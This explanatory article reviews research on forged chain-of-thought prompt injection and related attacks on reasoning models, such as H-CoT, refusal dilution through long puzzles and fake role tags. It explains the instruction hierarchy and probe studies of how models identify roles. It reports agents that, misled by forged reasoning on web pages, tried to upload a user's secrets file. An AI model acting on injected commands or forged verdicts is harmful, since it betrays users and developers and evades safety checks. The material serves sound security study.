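# Why forged-reasoning attacks may transfer across language models, and the defences tried against them

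## How a language model tells who is speaking

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Many current models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and base the answer on that work. This text is called a chain of thought, and users normally don't see all of it. In a forged-reasoning attack, an outsider writes text that imitates a chain of thought and puts it in a chat message or on a web page that the model will process. The model may then act on that text as if it were its own conclusion.

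Whether a forged-reasoning attack works depends on how the model distinguishes its own text from everyone else's. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts people, who can tell their thoughts from other people's speech because thoughts don't arrive through the ears, with language models, which take in everything through one channel.

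### One stream of tokens

A harmless example appears in OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the text format of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and run. The user types "What is 2 + 2?" and needs to see only the reply, "2 + 2 = 4."

The model works with a single string of text that contains more than the question and answer. In practice the string begins with a system message, which gives the date and some settings. The user's message comes next, and consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a marker that ends the heading, the question, and a closing marker. The software then adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It writes the label "analysis", which marks what follows as private reasoning, and then the reasoning itself: "User asks: 'What is 2 + 2?' Simple arithmetic. Provide answer."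 It closes that message, opens a new one with the label "final", and writes the answer.

The string reaches the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number. In gpt-oss, the digit 2 is token 17 and the digit 4 is token 19. The marker that opens a message is token 200006, and the one that closes it is 200007. These markers are special tokens, vocabulary entries used only to mark the text's structure. They appear in the same sequence as the words, and their effect on the model depends on its training.

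When an assistant can use tools (programs that search the web or run code, for example), its stream also contains tool calls and their results. In the guide's weather example, the user asks about San Francisco. The model writes a note that it needs the weather function, then writes the call, and the software appends the function's result, that it is sunny, as another message. The note stays in the input until the model gives its final answer, because the model needs it to continue. After that, the developer should drop the note from later inputs. So in the middle of a task, the model's real reasoning and text from outside are close together in one string.

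### Roles and the tags that mark them

The labels that mark who is speaking began as text that users typed into their prompts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued whatever text it received, so it might follow "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". People learned to put "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data contained many dialogues in this format, so the model would continue with an answer. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began adding the labels automatically. Developers later added messages for tool results and a separate section for reasoning. According to Ye and colleagues, each addition solved an immediate engineering problem, nobody planned the whole set, and much of the security of these systems now depends on it.

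Each label names the source of a stretch of text, called its role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the research paper behind that essay, uses five roles.

| Role | What it contains | What developers intend |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from whoever runs the model or the application | Outranks the user |
| User | Messages from the person using the assistant | The model follows them unless they conflict with the system role |
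| Reasoning | The model's chain of thought | The model acts on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's visible answers | The model stays consistent with them |
| Tool | Web pages, search results, program output | The model uses the information and takes no orders from it |

A role tag marks where a role's text begins or ends, and a chat template is the fixed pattern in which software wraps messages in these tags. Templates differ between model families. The gpt-oss template, for example, adds a developer role between system and user for the company that builds an application on the model. It also puts reasoning in a separate channel under the assistant role.

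A user can type the characters of a role tag into the chat box, but this normally achieves little because the provider's software encodes the user's message as ordinary text. A typed reasoning tag might reach the model as three ordinary tokens (an angle bracket, the word "think" and another angle bracket) instead of the one special token that opens a reasoning block.

That protection holds only where the provider controls the software. People who run an open model on their own machine can put real markers wherever they like. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can also send "assistant" messages that the model did not write, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. The protection also depends on correct labels, which *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats as a security requirement because developers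 train models to give more influence to any text inside a privileged tag.

### What authority each role carries

Early chat models had the labels but did not reliably rank them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's privileges. They proposed a ranking: system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions from different levels agree or conflict. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, because no higher-ranked message forbids it. It should ignore a customer's instruction to sell a car for a dollar, or refuse if it cannot proceed while ignoring it. The trained model was 63% better at keeping its system message secret. It also resisted jailbreaks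 better, though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made it sometimes refuse harmless requests.

This ranking is the instruction hierarchy, and developers have since refined it. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI puts a layer of fixed rules above the system role and gives assistant and tool messages no authority of their own. However, a model needs more than the role tag to judge well which instructions to follow. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file, and so lends authority to text that arrives as tool output. A user may also paste in an article without noticing an instruction planted at the end, which is then tagged "user" although the user didn't write it.

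In the gpt-oss format, reasoning counts as an assistant message, which ranks below the user's, yet it steers everything the model writes afterwards. OpenAI defines the chain of thought as text "used to guide the model's behavior". Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning would be useless if the model had to work out every conclusion again before acting on it. The influence of reasoning therefore comes from its function, and a rule about whose instructions take priority does little to limit it.

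Models also make safety decisions in the same text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model the company's written safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives that model various requests with the relevant rules, collects answers whose chains of thought refer to the rules, and deletes the supplied rules from the examples. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules without being shown them. A second model with access to the rules then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Earlier methods used such rules only to sort good answers from bad, so the model being trained never saw their wording.

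OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, and the method did well on the company's jailbreak tests. As a result, the model often decides whether to refuse within its chain of thought, which is the text a forger imitates. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deliberative alignment as helpful but not a complete solution.

### Attacks, and how researchers score them

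A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to abandon its safety training, for instance by explaining something it would normally refuse to. A prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat text with little authority as if it came from a higher role. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website, and the page contains a line telling AI models to recommend a certain brand of frying pan. If the summary recommends the pan, the model has treated the page's text, which a tool returned, as an instruction from the user. This is an indirect injection, since the instruction came from a third party's content. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, perhaps to make a shop's assistant disregard the shop's rules.

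Researchers define "prompt injection" differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for attacks in which an outsider works against what the user wants, and uses "jailbreak" when the user works against the model's designer. Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role, so their definition covers forged reasoning whether it arrives in a chat message or on a web page. Their definition is more useful here because the two routes may exploit the same weakness.

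The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 30 out of 100 doctored recipe pages get the model to promote the frying pan, the rate is 30%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the attacker tried. A static test runs a fixed list of attack texts, usually ones already in circulation. In an adaptive test, the attacker takes the defence into account and repeatedly revises the attack based on the results, with a generous budget of time and computing power.

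Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and human testers. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may therefore mean that a defence stops the attack, or only that it stops the wording tested.

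Testing has since become stricter, and Ye and colleagues note that the leading companies now test mainly with iterative or adaptive attacks. They cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. They expect skilled human attackers to do better.

### Recognising the attack or recognising the source

Suppose the assistant ignores the line about the frying pan. The line may have resembled attacks in the model's training data, which often contain sentences addressed to AI models. Or the model may have identified the line as part of a tool message, which has no authority to give orders. Ye and colleagues call these mechanisms attack memorisation and role perception; plainer names are pattern recognition and source recognition. The user gets a clean summary either way. But if the attacker rewords the line, pattern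 recognition helps only if the new wording is close enough to something in the training data, while source recognition works regardless of the wording.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard tests can't distinguish a model that attends to roles from one that doesn't. The hostile text is always in the user's message, in both training and evaluation, so a model can score well while ignoring roles. The researchers therefore moved the text. They wrote a system message that limited what the model could help with, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits. They put this sentence in the user's message in one version and at the end of the system message, where it had the developer's authority, in the other.

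Ordinary GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system message, so the source made some difference. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data based on the instruction hierarchy, the refusal rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had taught the model to refuse when the sentence appeared, largely regardless of its source.

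This test suggests that the training did not teach source recognition. If it had, the gap between the two versions should have grown, but it almost vanished. The evidence is limited because the model is old and a system message that sets a limit and then cancels it is strange, so refusing is not obviously the wrong response.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to carry out the task in the system message and to treat the user's text only as material for that task. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the outputs hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to carry out certain kinds of task, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but Wang and colleagues expect a new shortcut to appear after every such repair.

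The gpt-oss models may show the same split between spotting familiar attacks and respecting roles. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models roughly match o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on a test of known jailbreaks, but do worse than o4-mini when a user's message tries to override the system message. OpenAI had no explanation for the gap, and several are possible, but it would be expected if the two abilities develop separately.

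Failures are no easier to interpret from a model's output. A model that obeys a planted command may have misidentified it as the user's. Ye and colleagues point out that it may equally have identified the true source but not followed the instruction hierarchy, and the output would look the same.

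## What forged reasoning is and how it differs from similar attacks

Suppose a company's cooking assistant has a system message telling it to help only with recipes. A user asks whether it will rain on Saturday, and the assistant declines to answer and offers a soup recipe instead. The user might then argue that the weather matters because of a planned barbecue. This is ordinary persuasion, and the assistant can weigh it as something a user said.

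Suppose the user sends the question again with a few lines added underneath, written like the assistant's own working notes. According to these notes, the user wants Saturday's forecast, the rules allow weather questions from anyone who owns an umbrella, and this user owns one, so the assistant should answer. No such rule exists. The company's software tags the whole message as the user's, and the assistant writes its real reasoning as usual before it replies. If the attack works, the assistant repeats in its real reasoning that weather questions are allowed, then gives the user a forecast.

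The added lines are forged reasoning, which is text in a user message or tool output that imitates the model's chain of thought. Outsiders can write in both places, so the text's role tag gives it little or no authority. But the text reads like the model's own thinking, so it presents the decision as already made. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or its real reasoning. The same lines could be on a recipe page that the assistant opens, and would then arrive as tool output.

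The forged lines in this example get around a limit the company set in the system message, while those in the chat experiments below get around refusals the developer trained into the model.

### The contest that produced the attack

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models and opened a red-teaming contest, in which people attack a system to find its faults, on 5 August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reported a $500,000 prize fund for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a Munich research centre.

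Ye and colleagues won a prize in a safety evaluation competition on OpenAI's gpt-oss with an attack they named CoT Forgery. Durner, another prize-winner, named it as a favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. In the contest version, the forged text claimed that a user with a lucky coin could receive restricted information. The entry also included a classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, that grouped the forged text with the model's own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on o4-mini.

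The gpt-oss models were convenient to imitate because OpenAI made their full chain of thought visible. Ye and colleagues recall that OpenAI's reasoning models had a very distinct style at the time, with a lot of deliberation about safety, which they think probably came from deliberative alignment. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, separately attacked gpt-oss-20b and also used its visible reasoning as a guide. They think a model that discusses its policy in the open is easier to interpret, but also easier to attack.

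### Results in chat

In their paper, Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models: the two gpt-oss models, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. They used StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a passage of forged reasoning. They sent the request and the passage as one message, and did not revise it when an attempt failed.

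| Condition | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| Bare requests and standard jailbreaks, all six models | 0–4% |
| Forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | Over 80% |
| Forged reasoning, GPT-5 series | 17–52% |

The average with forged reasoning was about 60%. The comparison with bare requests is better controlled than the one with standard jailbreaks, because the researchers ran the bare requests themselves under the same settings but took the jailbreak figures from OpenAI's reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers. It counted an attack as successful only if the model supplied what was requested, and as a failure if the answer steered towards something harmless. Its instructions did not include checking whether the information was correct, so the rates are a better measure of how often the models were willing to help than of how much harm the answers could do.

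The attacker had only one attempt per request, so a persistent attacker could probably reach higher rates. The GPT-5 series may have had lower rates because OpenAI had given it additional safety mechanisms. The models tested were from 2025, and in mid-2026 Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack.

### Results with agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. Ye and colleagues gave agents a command line and a workspace containing a file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page. In the same request, they warned the agents not to execute malicious commands hidden in the page.

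The researchers made two doctored versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version hid a command, worded as if the user had written it, to send the secrets to an outside server. The other hid the same kind of command, followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that concluded the upload was allowed. A model then read the full record of each run and counted the attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed.

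The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on the other models. When the page also contained the forged paragraph, a verdict written in the agent's own style, the command succeeded 56–70% of the time on every model tested.

The forged paragraph, though, added both a reason for the upload and a voice like the model's, so the agent results can't show which one caused the effect. A third set of pages, giving the same reason in ordinary prose, would have separated them. Ye and colleagues ran that comparison in chat. When they reworded the forgeries to remove the reasoning style but keep the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

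### Why persuasion is a poor explanation

A forged passage contains an argument, but its success may not depend on the model finding that argument convincing. If it did, better arguments should work better. Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the justifications in their chat forgeries with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, had a dog or carried a lucky coin, or that it was after ten at night. These succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible justifications.

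The umbrella rule in the cooking example is absurd in the same way. A more sensible forgery might claim that the company had extended the service to weather forecasts for the summer. If the result carries over, the sensible version would give the attacker almost no advantage over the absurd one. The model could identify umbrellas as irrelevant if asked, but it doesn't apply that check to a conclusion it treats as its own.

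As further support, Ye and colleagues report that CoT Forgery doesn't become less effective as requests become more extreme. Most jailbreaks do, because the model has more grounds to reject the attacker's argument. The researchers argue that if the model treats the decision to comply as one it has already made, there is no argument to reject.

The absurd justifications rule out every version of the persuasion account except one, which is unlikely. Both kinds of forgery cite an invented rule, and a model might accept any confidently stated rule without checking whether it is sensible or who stated it. But the reworded forgeries cited the same rules and mostly failed.

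One published agent transcript fits less well with the claim that models simply execute a forged conclusion. After reading the page, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then accepted the forged exception and tried to upload the file. A model may therefore check forged reasoning to some extent while still giving it far more weight than it would give a stranger's claim.

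### Who controls what in similar attacks

Several other attacks also exploit a model's reasoning or its role tags. Two of them have names easily confused with CoT Forgery. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) imitated the working steps that a model displays when it has already agreed to help. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) made models reason at length about something harmless before they reached a harmful request. The table applies each attack to the cooking assistant.

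| Attack | What the outsider supplies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning (CoT Forgery) | A user message or web page with imitation notes concluding that weather questions are allowed | The model treats an outsider's verdict as its own |
| Prefilled reasoning | The same notes, placed inside the real reasoning slot | The tag says "reasoning", but the model did not write the text |
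| Fake tags | A user message with typed labels claiming that the next lines are the assistant's reasoning | The model takes a written claim about a role for the role itself |
| H-CoT | A weather question with imitation notes on how to work out the forecast, and nothing on whether it is allowed | The model continues the work without checking the rule |
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | A long puzzle about scheduling dishes, with the weather question at the end | The model's own long reasoning weakens its tendency to refuse |

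**Prefilled reasoning** requires more control than forged reasoning, because the attacker must run the model or use an interface that accepts raw text in place of the model's reasoning. The role tag doesn't expose the attack, since even a model that relied on tags alone would treat the text as its own reasoning. The model would have to recognise that it hadn't written the text.

Even text in a model's real reasoning slot doesn't always determine its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to such interventions, although a change of style can affect them. If models can recover from bad text in that slot, their reliance on their own reasoning has limits, and those limits should apply to forged reasoning too.

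Experiments by Roe and colleagues in Chicago show how easily the categories overlap. They wrote text that imitated gpt-oss-20b complying with a request and sent it through two interfaces. One put the text in place of the model's reasoning, which made it a prefill. The other, a chat interface, put it in the user's message, and the model still wrote its own reasoning afterwards, as in CoT Forgery. In both cases they surrounded the text with special tokens so that it would pass for real model output, which is a fake-tag attack. They also repeated the imitation many times.

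The attack eventually succeeded on about 85% of requests through the chat interface, with several rewordings tried for each. That figure isn't comparable with Ye and colleagues' results, which came from single attempts. We also can't tell from it how much the imitation contributed, because the tokens and the repetition may have contributed too. More repetition helped only up to a point. Roe and colleagues suggest that heavily repeated text stops resembling the model's real reasoning, which is never so repetitive.

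Their transcripts also show forged conclusions failing at different stages. Sometimes the model's real reasoning began in favour of complying but ended in a refusal. In one case, the reasoning ended in favour of complying, but the final answer was still a refusal.

**Fake tags** give text a false label, which forged reasoning doesn't need. If the provider's software lets a real special token through in a user's message, the model receives a false label identical to a true one, and the software is at fault. But a label can influence the model even when it is ordinary text. Ye and colleagues found that putting "User:" in front of a command on a web page made a model more likely to treat the command as the user's. Removing special tokens from outside text would therefore block only some fake tags, and it would not stop forged reasoning such as the umbrella notes.

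### H-CoT and the missing safety check

H-CoT is the attack most similar to CoT Forgery. It also places imitation reasoning in the user's message, so it fits the broad definition of forged reasoning, but the content of that reasoning differs between the two attacks.

Kuo and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into two phases. In the justification phase, the model checks whether its rules permit an answer, and in the execution phase, it works out the answer. The phases can alternate, but a model that refuses usually doesn't reach the execution phase. In early 2025, the interfaces of several commercial models showed users a version of this reasoning, which gave attackers samples to copy.

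The researchers first tried forging the justification. They changed a displayed verdict to declare the request compliant with policy and put it in the user's message, but OpenAI's o1 consistently refused. The attack worked when they left out the verdict and instead supplied imitation execution steps, based on reasoning that o1 had displayed for harmless questions. They argue that a stated verdict prompts the model to compare the request with its policy, while half-finished work leads it straight to finishing the task. They support this with an argument from information theory, which they call an analogy, not a proof.

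For the main test, Kuo and colleagues wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as material for a training course. In January 2025, they tried each request ten times on o1 and o3-mini and five times on o1-pro.

| Model | Success with the plain request | Success with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |

All the imitation steps came from o1. They worked on o3-mini even though the version tested didn't display its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 refused only about 20% of the plain requests, and H-CoT reduced that to 4%.

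The failed first attempt is hard to fit into a single explanation of these attacks, because CoT Forgery also supplies a forged verdict, and it succeeded on most requests to o4-mini later that year. The two attacks targeted different models with different text. The reasoning that o1 displayed was a summary, so a forgery based on it would copy the summary's style rather than that of the underlying chain of thought. Such a forgery should be weak if models recognise their reasoning by its style, but the imitation execution steps came from the same summaries and succeeded. H-CoT may therefore depend less on the model mistaking who wrote the text, and more on the model being led to continue without checking the request.

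Ye and colleagues argue that H-CoT and other attacks on reasoning exploit the same confusion about roles as CoT Forgery. They say it is an open question whether further families of attack do too, and the evidence from o1 is a good reason to keep it open.

H-CoT succeeded less often when Zhao and colleagues ran their own implementation on 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. Its success rate was 60% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% on o4-mini, 66% on Grok 3 Mini and 11% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These lower rates don't contradict the original results, because the models were newer and the requests were different, but they do show that near-total success on the o-series was not typical.

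### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues used those figures as a baseline for their own attack, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. The outsider controls only the user's message, which contains a difficult, harmless puzzle followed by the harmful request. The model works on the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, and then answers the request. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. An automated attacker revised each prompt based on the model's replies, so the attack was more persistent than Ye and colleagues' single attempts.

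The idea came from a small pilot on s1-32B, an open model. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

To find out why, the researchers examined the internal activations of another open model, Qwen3-14B, and found a refusal direction, a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this pattern raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests cut the model's compliance from 94% to 1%. The pattern therefore strongly influences refusal, at least in this model.

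Zhao and colleagues then measured the strength of the pattern after puzzle reasoning ranging from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, the pattern weakened as the reasoning grew longer, but it hardly changed for harmless ones. They call this weakening refusal dilution. They attribute it to the harmful words becoming a small part of everything the model is attending to, which leaves the signal to refuse too weak to take effect.

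The length of the reasoning probably explains only part of the attack's success. In a test of 50 requests on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. If longer reasoning always weakened refusal, and the setting controlled length, success should have been highest at the high setting. Zhao and colleagues point out that the setting and the length of the visible reasoning are related but distinct.

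In this attack, the puzzle comes from the user, under a user tag, and the model itself writes the long chain of thought that follows, so the attack doesn't require the model to mistake who wrote any of the text. A model that identified the source of every token correctly would resist the umbrella notes, but it could still answer the weather question after a long enough puzzle.

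## Whether models recognise their own reasoning by its style

Unlike Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, CoT Forgery is supposed to work because the model mistakes an outsider's text for its own. Ye and colleagues call this mistake role confusion. Their explanation of the attack has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trusts text that it takes for its own reasoning, and acts on the conclusions without checking them again.
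2. It identifies that text more by how it is written than by the role tag around it.
3. An outsider's text therefore gains the same trust if it is written in the right way.

The success of absurd justifications supports the premise about trust, because a model should have rejected those arguments if it had attributed them to someone else. The premise about style is more surprising, since developers add role tags so that models don't have to guess who is speaking. Ye and colleagues compare the model to someone who judges a stranger's profession by clothes and speech instead of checking an identity card. Style and tags usually indicate the same speaker, so normal use doesn't reveal which one the model relies on.

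The argument also holds only if the model complies because it has misjudged the source of the text.

### How a role probe works

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property from those numbers. A role probe predicts which role's tags surround the token.

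Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe because their tags and style are correlated. Text in user tags tends to be a question or request, while text in reasoning tags reads like analysis. A probe trained on conversations could score well just by detecting questions and analysis, and then it wouldn't help show whether the model relies on tags or style.

Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages, such as "Beginners BBQ Class!", from large collections of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles, which gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. They ran the sequences through the model, recorded the activations for the words of each passage but not for the tags, and trained the probe to predict which tags had surrounded the passage. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe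 can only learn from how the tags affect the activations.

Many chat templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the visible answer always follows a block of reasoning. The researchers filled that block with random text of varying length so that the probe couldn't just learn how far a token was from the reasoning tag. They also put matching filler at the start of the other copies so that the probe couldn't rely on a token's position in the sequence.

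The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For each role *r* it learns a list of weights, *w_r*, and a constant, *b_r*. It multiplies the activation at token *t*, written *h_t*, by the weights and adds the constant to get a score for that role. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*r* | *h_t*) = exp(*w_r* · *h_t* + *b_r*) / Σ_s exp(*w_s* · *h_t* + *b_s*)

The sum in the lower half runs over all the roles. CoTness is the probability that the probe gives to the reasoning role:

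CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h_t*)

For example, if a token's score is 4 for reasoning and 1 for each of the other four roles, its CoTness is about 83%. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Because each score is a weighted sum, each role has a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving an activation in that direction raises the role's score. Researchers push activations along such a direction to try to change which role a model assigns to a text.

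Ye and colleagues trained a probe at each layer and mostly report results from the middle layers. They accepted a probe only if it identified both the tags around neutral text it hadn't seen before and the roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

The method works better on some models than others. Ye and colleagues could easily separate user text from assistant text in every model they tested, but could separate reasoning less often. They found all roles unusually easy to separate in gpt-oss-20b, the model that provides the detailed evidence about CoTness. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes built the same way on Gemma and Qwen models did significantly worse than the paper's own.

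### The gardening conversation

Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas should grow them indoors or outdoors. The model reasoned before each answer. The researchers then fed the transcript back to the model in three versions: with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

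| Original role of the text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the probe separated the roles well, giving the user's messages a CoTness of 3% and the visible answers 5%. Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, although the probe had learned only from the effect of tags and should have had little left to detect. When user tags surrounded everything, the model's earlier reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%.

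Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature meaning roughly "this is my reasoning". Reasoning tags activate it, but a reasoning-like style activates it more strongly. They found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b and three other models for user-style text placed inside tool tags.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the model can recognise its reasoning without tags than that it relies on style to do so. With the tags removed, the transcript still follows the normal order of question, plan and answer, and the plan still has a distinct subject, which is what the user wants. A model could use any of these cues. Ye and colleagues use "style" as shorthand for a wider group of cues that an outsider can control, including position and plain statements about who is speaking.

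Position has an especially strong effect on the system role. The researchers took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. The system message scored about 5% on Systemness, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. System messages normally come first, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes first as the system's text.

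The probe may also fail to distinguish reasoning-like writing from reasoning tags. Its training text was all neutral, so it wasn't trained to ignore style. If the model represents reasoning-like writing and reasoning tags by different but partly overlapping patterns, the probe would give reasoning-like writing a high CoTness even if the model kept the two apart elsewhere in its activations. Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they describe the shared feature as the same only up to overlapping projections. Their case that the probe measures something the model uses therefore depends on whether the probe's scores are related to the model's behaviour.

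### Taking the style out of a forgery

The destyling experiment instead reworded the attack text and left the model unchanged. This cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, and the rate dropped in every model that Ye and colleagues tested.

A complete rewording changes many things at once, so they also changed one feature at a time. Each partial version kept the whole argument.

| Version of the forgery | CoTness | Success rate |
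|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure made ordinary | 42% | 26% |
| Fully reworded | 20% | 10% |

Changing sentence structure alone lowered the attack's success rate the most, by 35 percentage points. Replacing a single phrase lowered it by 19 points, and replacing four more made no further difference. Changing pronouns had little effect. The separate reductions add up to more than the reduction from the full rewording, so the features' effects must overlap.

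The order of these effects is more reliable than their size. The paper presents the table as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the success rates in the first and last rows are the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b answered more than 80% of the forged requests in the main test. If the rows in between are for gpt-oss-20b only, its true reductions are larger than the table suggests.

The single-phrase edit is the most informative result, because it leaves the forgery's argument, length and tone almost unchanged. It is hard to see why two words would make an argument so much less persuasive, but they might matter to a model that uses them as a sign of its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b can depend on even smaller details. In its vocabulary, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. Reasoning starts directly after a tag, so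 its first word has no space before it. For one common opening word, the version without a space strongly raised CoTness, while the version with a space did not.

The probe gave similar results on the forgeries themselves. Forged reasoning in a user message had an average CoTness of 79% and a Userness of 3%. The model's genuine reasoning had a CoTness of only 68%. Ye and colleagues think the forgeries score higher because they contain more of the typical markers than real reasoning does. CoTness was low at the start of a forged passage and climbed as the passage went on. After full rewording, average CoTness was 29% and Userness 63%, so the probe now identified the text as mostly the user's. (The lower figure in the table is from the separate test of individual features.)

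In the attacks on agents, the forged paragraph had a CoTness of 84% even though it arrived in a web page. The hidden command that came with it had a Userness of 51% and a Toolness of 33%. These scores suggest that the model treated the forged paragraph as its own thinking and leaned towards treating the command as a request from the user.

### The model's own style, or the style of reasoning

If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, it might notice reasoning that someone else has written. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on four open models from different developers, including gpt-oss-120b. They placed a chain of thought in the model's real reasoning slot, altered it in half the cases, and asked the model whether it had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

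The models did only slightly better than that, and often not significantly better, even when the researchers had replaced the entire chain of thought with another model's work on the same problem. In early trials, where the models were not warned that the reasoning might have been changed, they did no better than chance. They were about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that models have a general ability to notice odd reasoning, but no special knowledge of their own style.

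These results don't contradict the role-confusion account. The text was in the real reasoning slot, where the tag and the style both marked it as reasoning, so the two didn't conflict. The researchers also asked the model to state its judgement, and a model may represent a difference internally that it can't report. But the results do narrow the premise about style. The model may recognise the kind of writing that usually fills its reasoning slot and accept it whoever wrote it. That would fit with forgeries by Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring a higher CoTness than gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning. If so, a few markers could matter more than a close overall likeness.

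### Predicting which attacks succeed

If role confusion causes compliance, attacks that cause more confusion should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the forged text in 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, using one original and one reworded forgery for each of 313 requests. They then grouped the attempts by CoTness. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The probe uses only the input, so CoTness can be measured before the model writes anything.

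The range is wide partly because of how the researchers built the sample. Half of the attempts were original forgeries, which had high CoTness and usually succeeded, and the other half were reworded versions, which had low CoTness and usually failed. Any measure that could tell the two halves apart would predict success well, whether or not the model used it. A stricter test would be whether, among the original forgeries alone, those with higher CoTness succeed more often.

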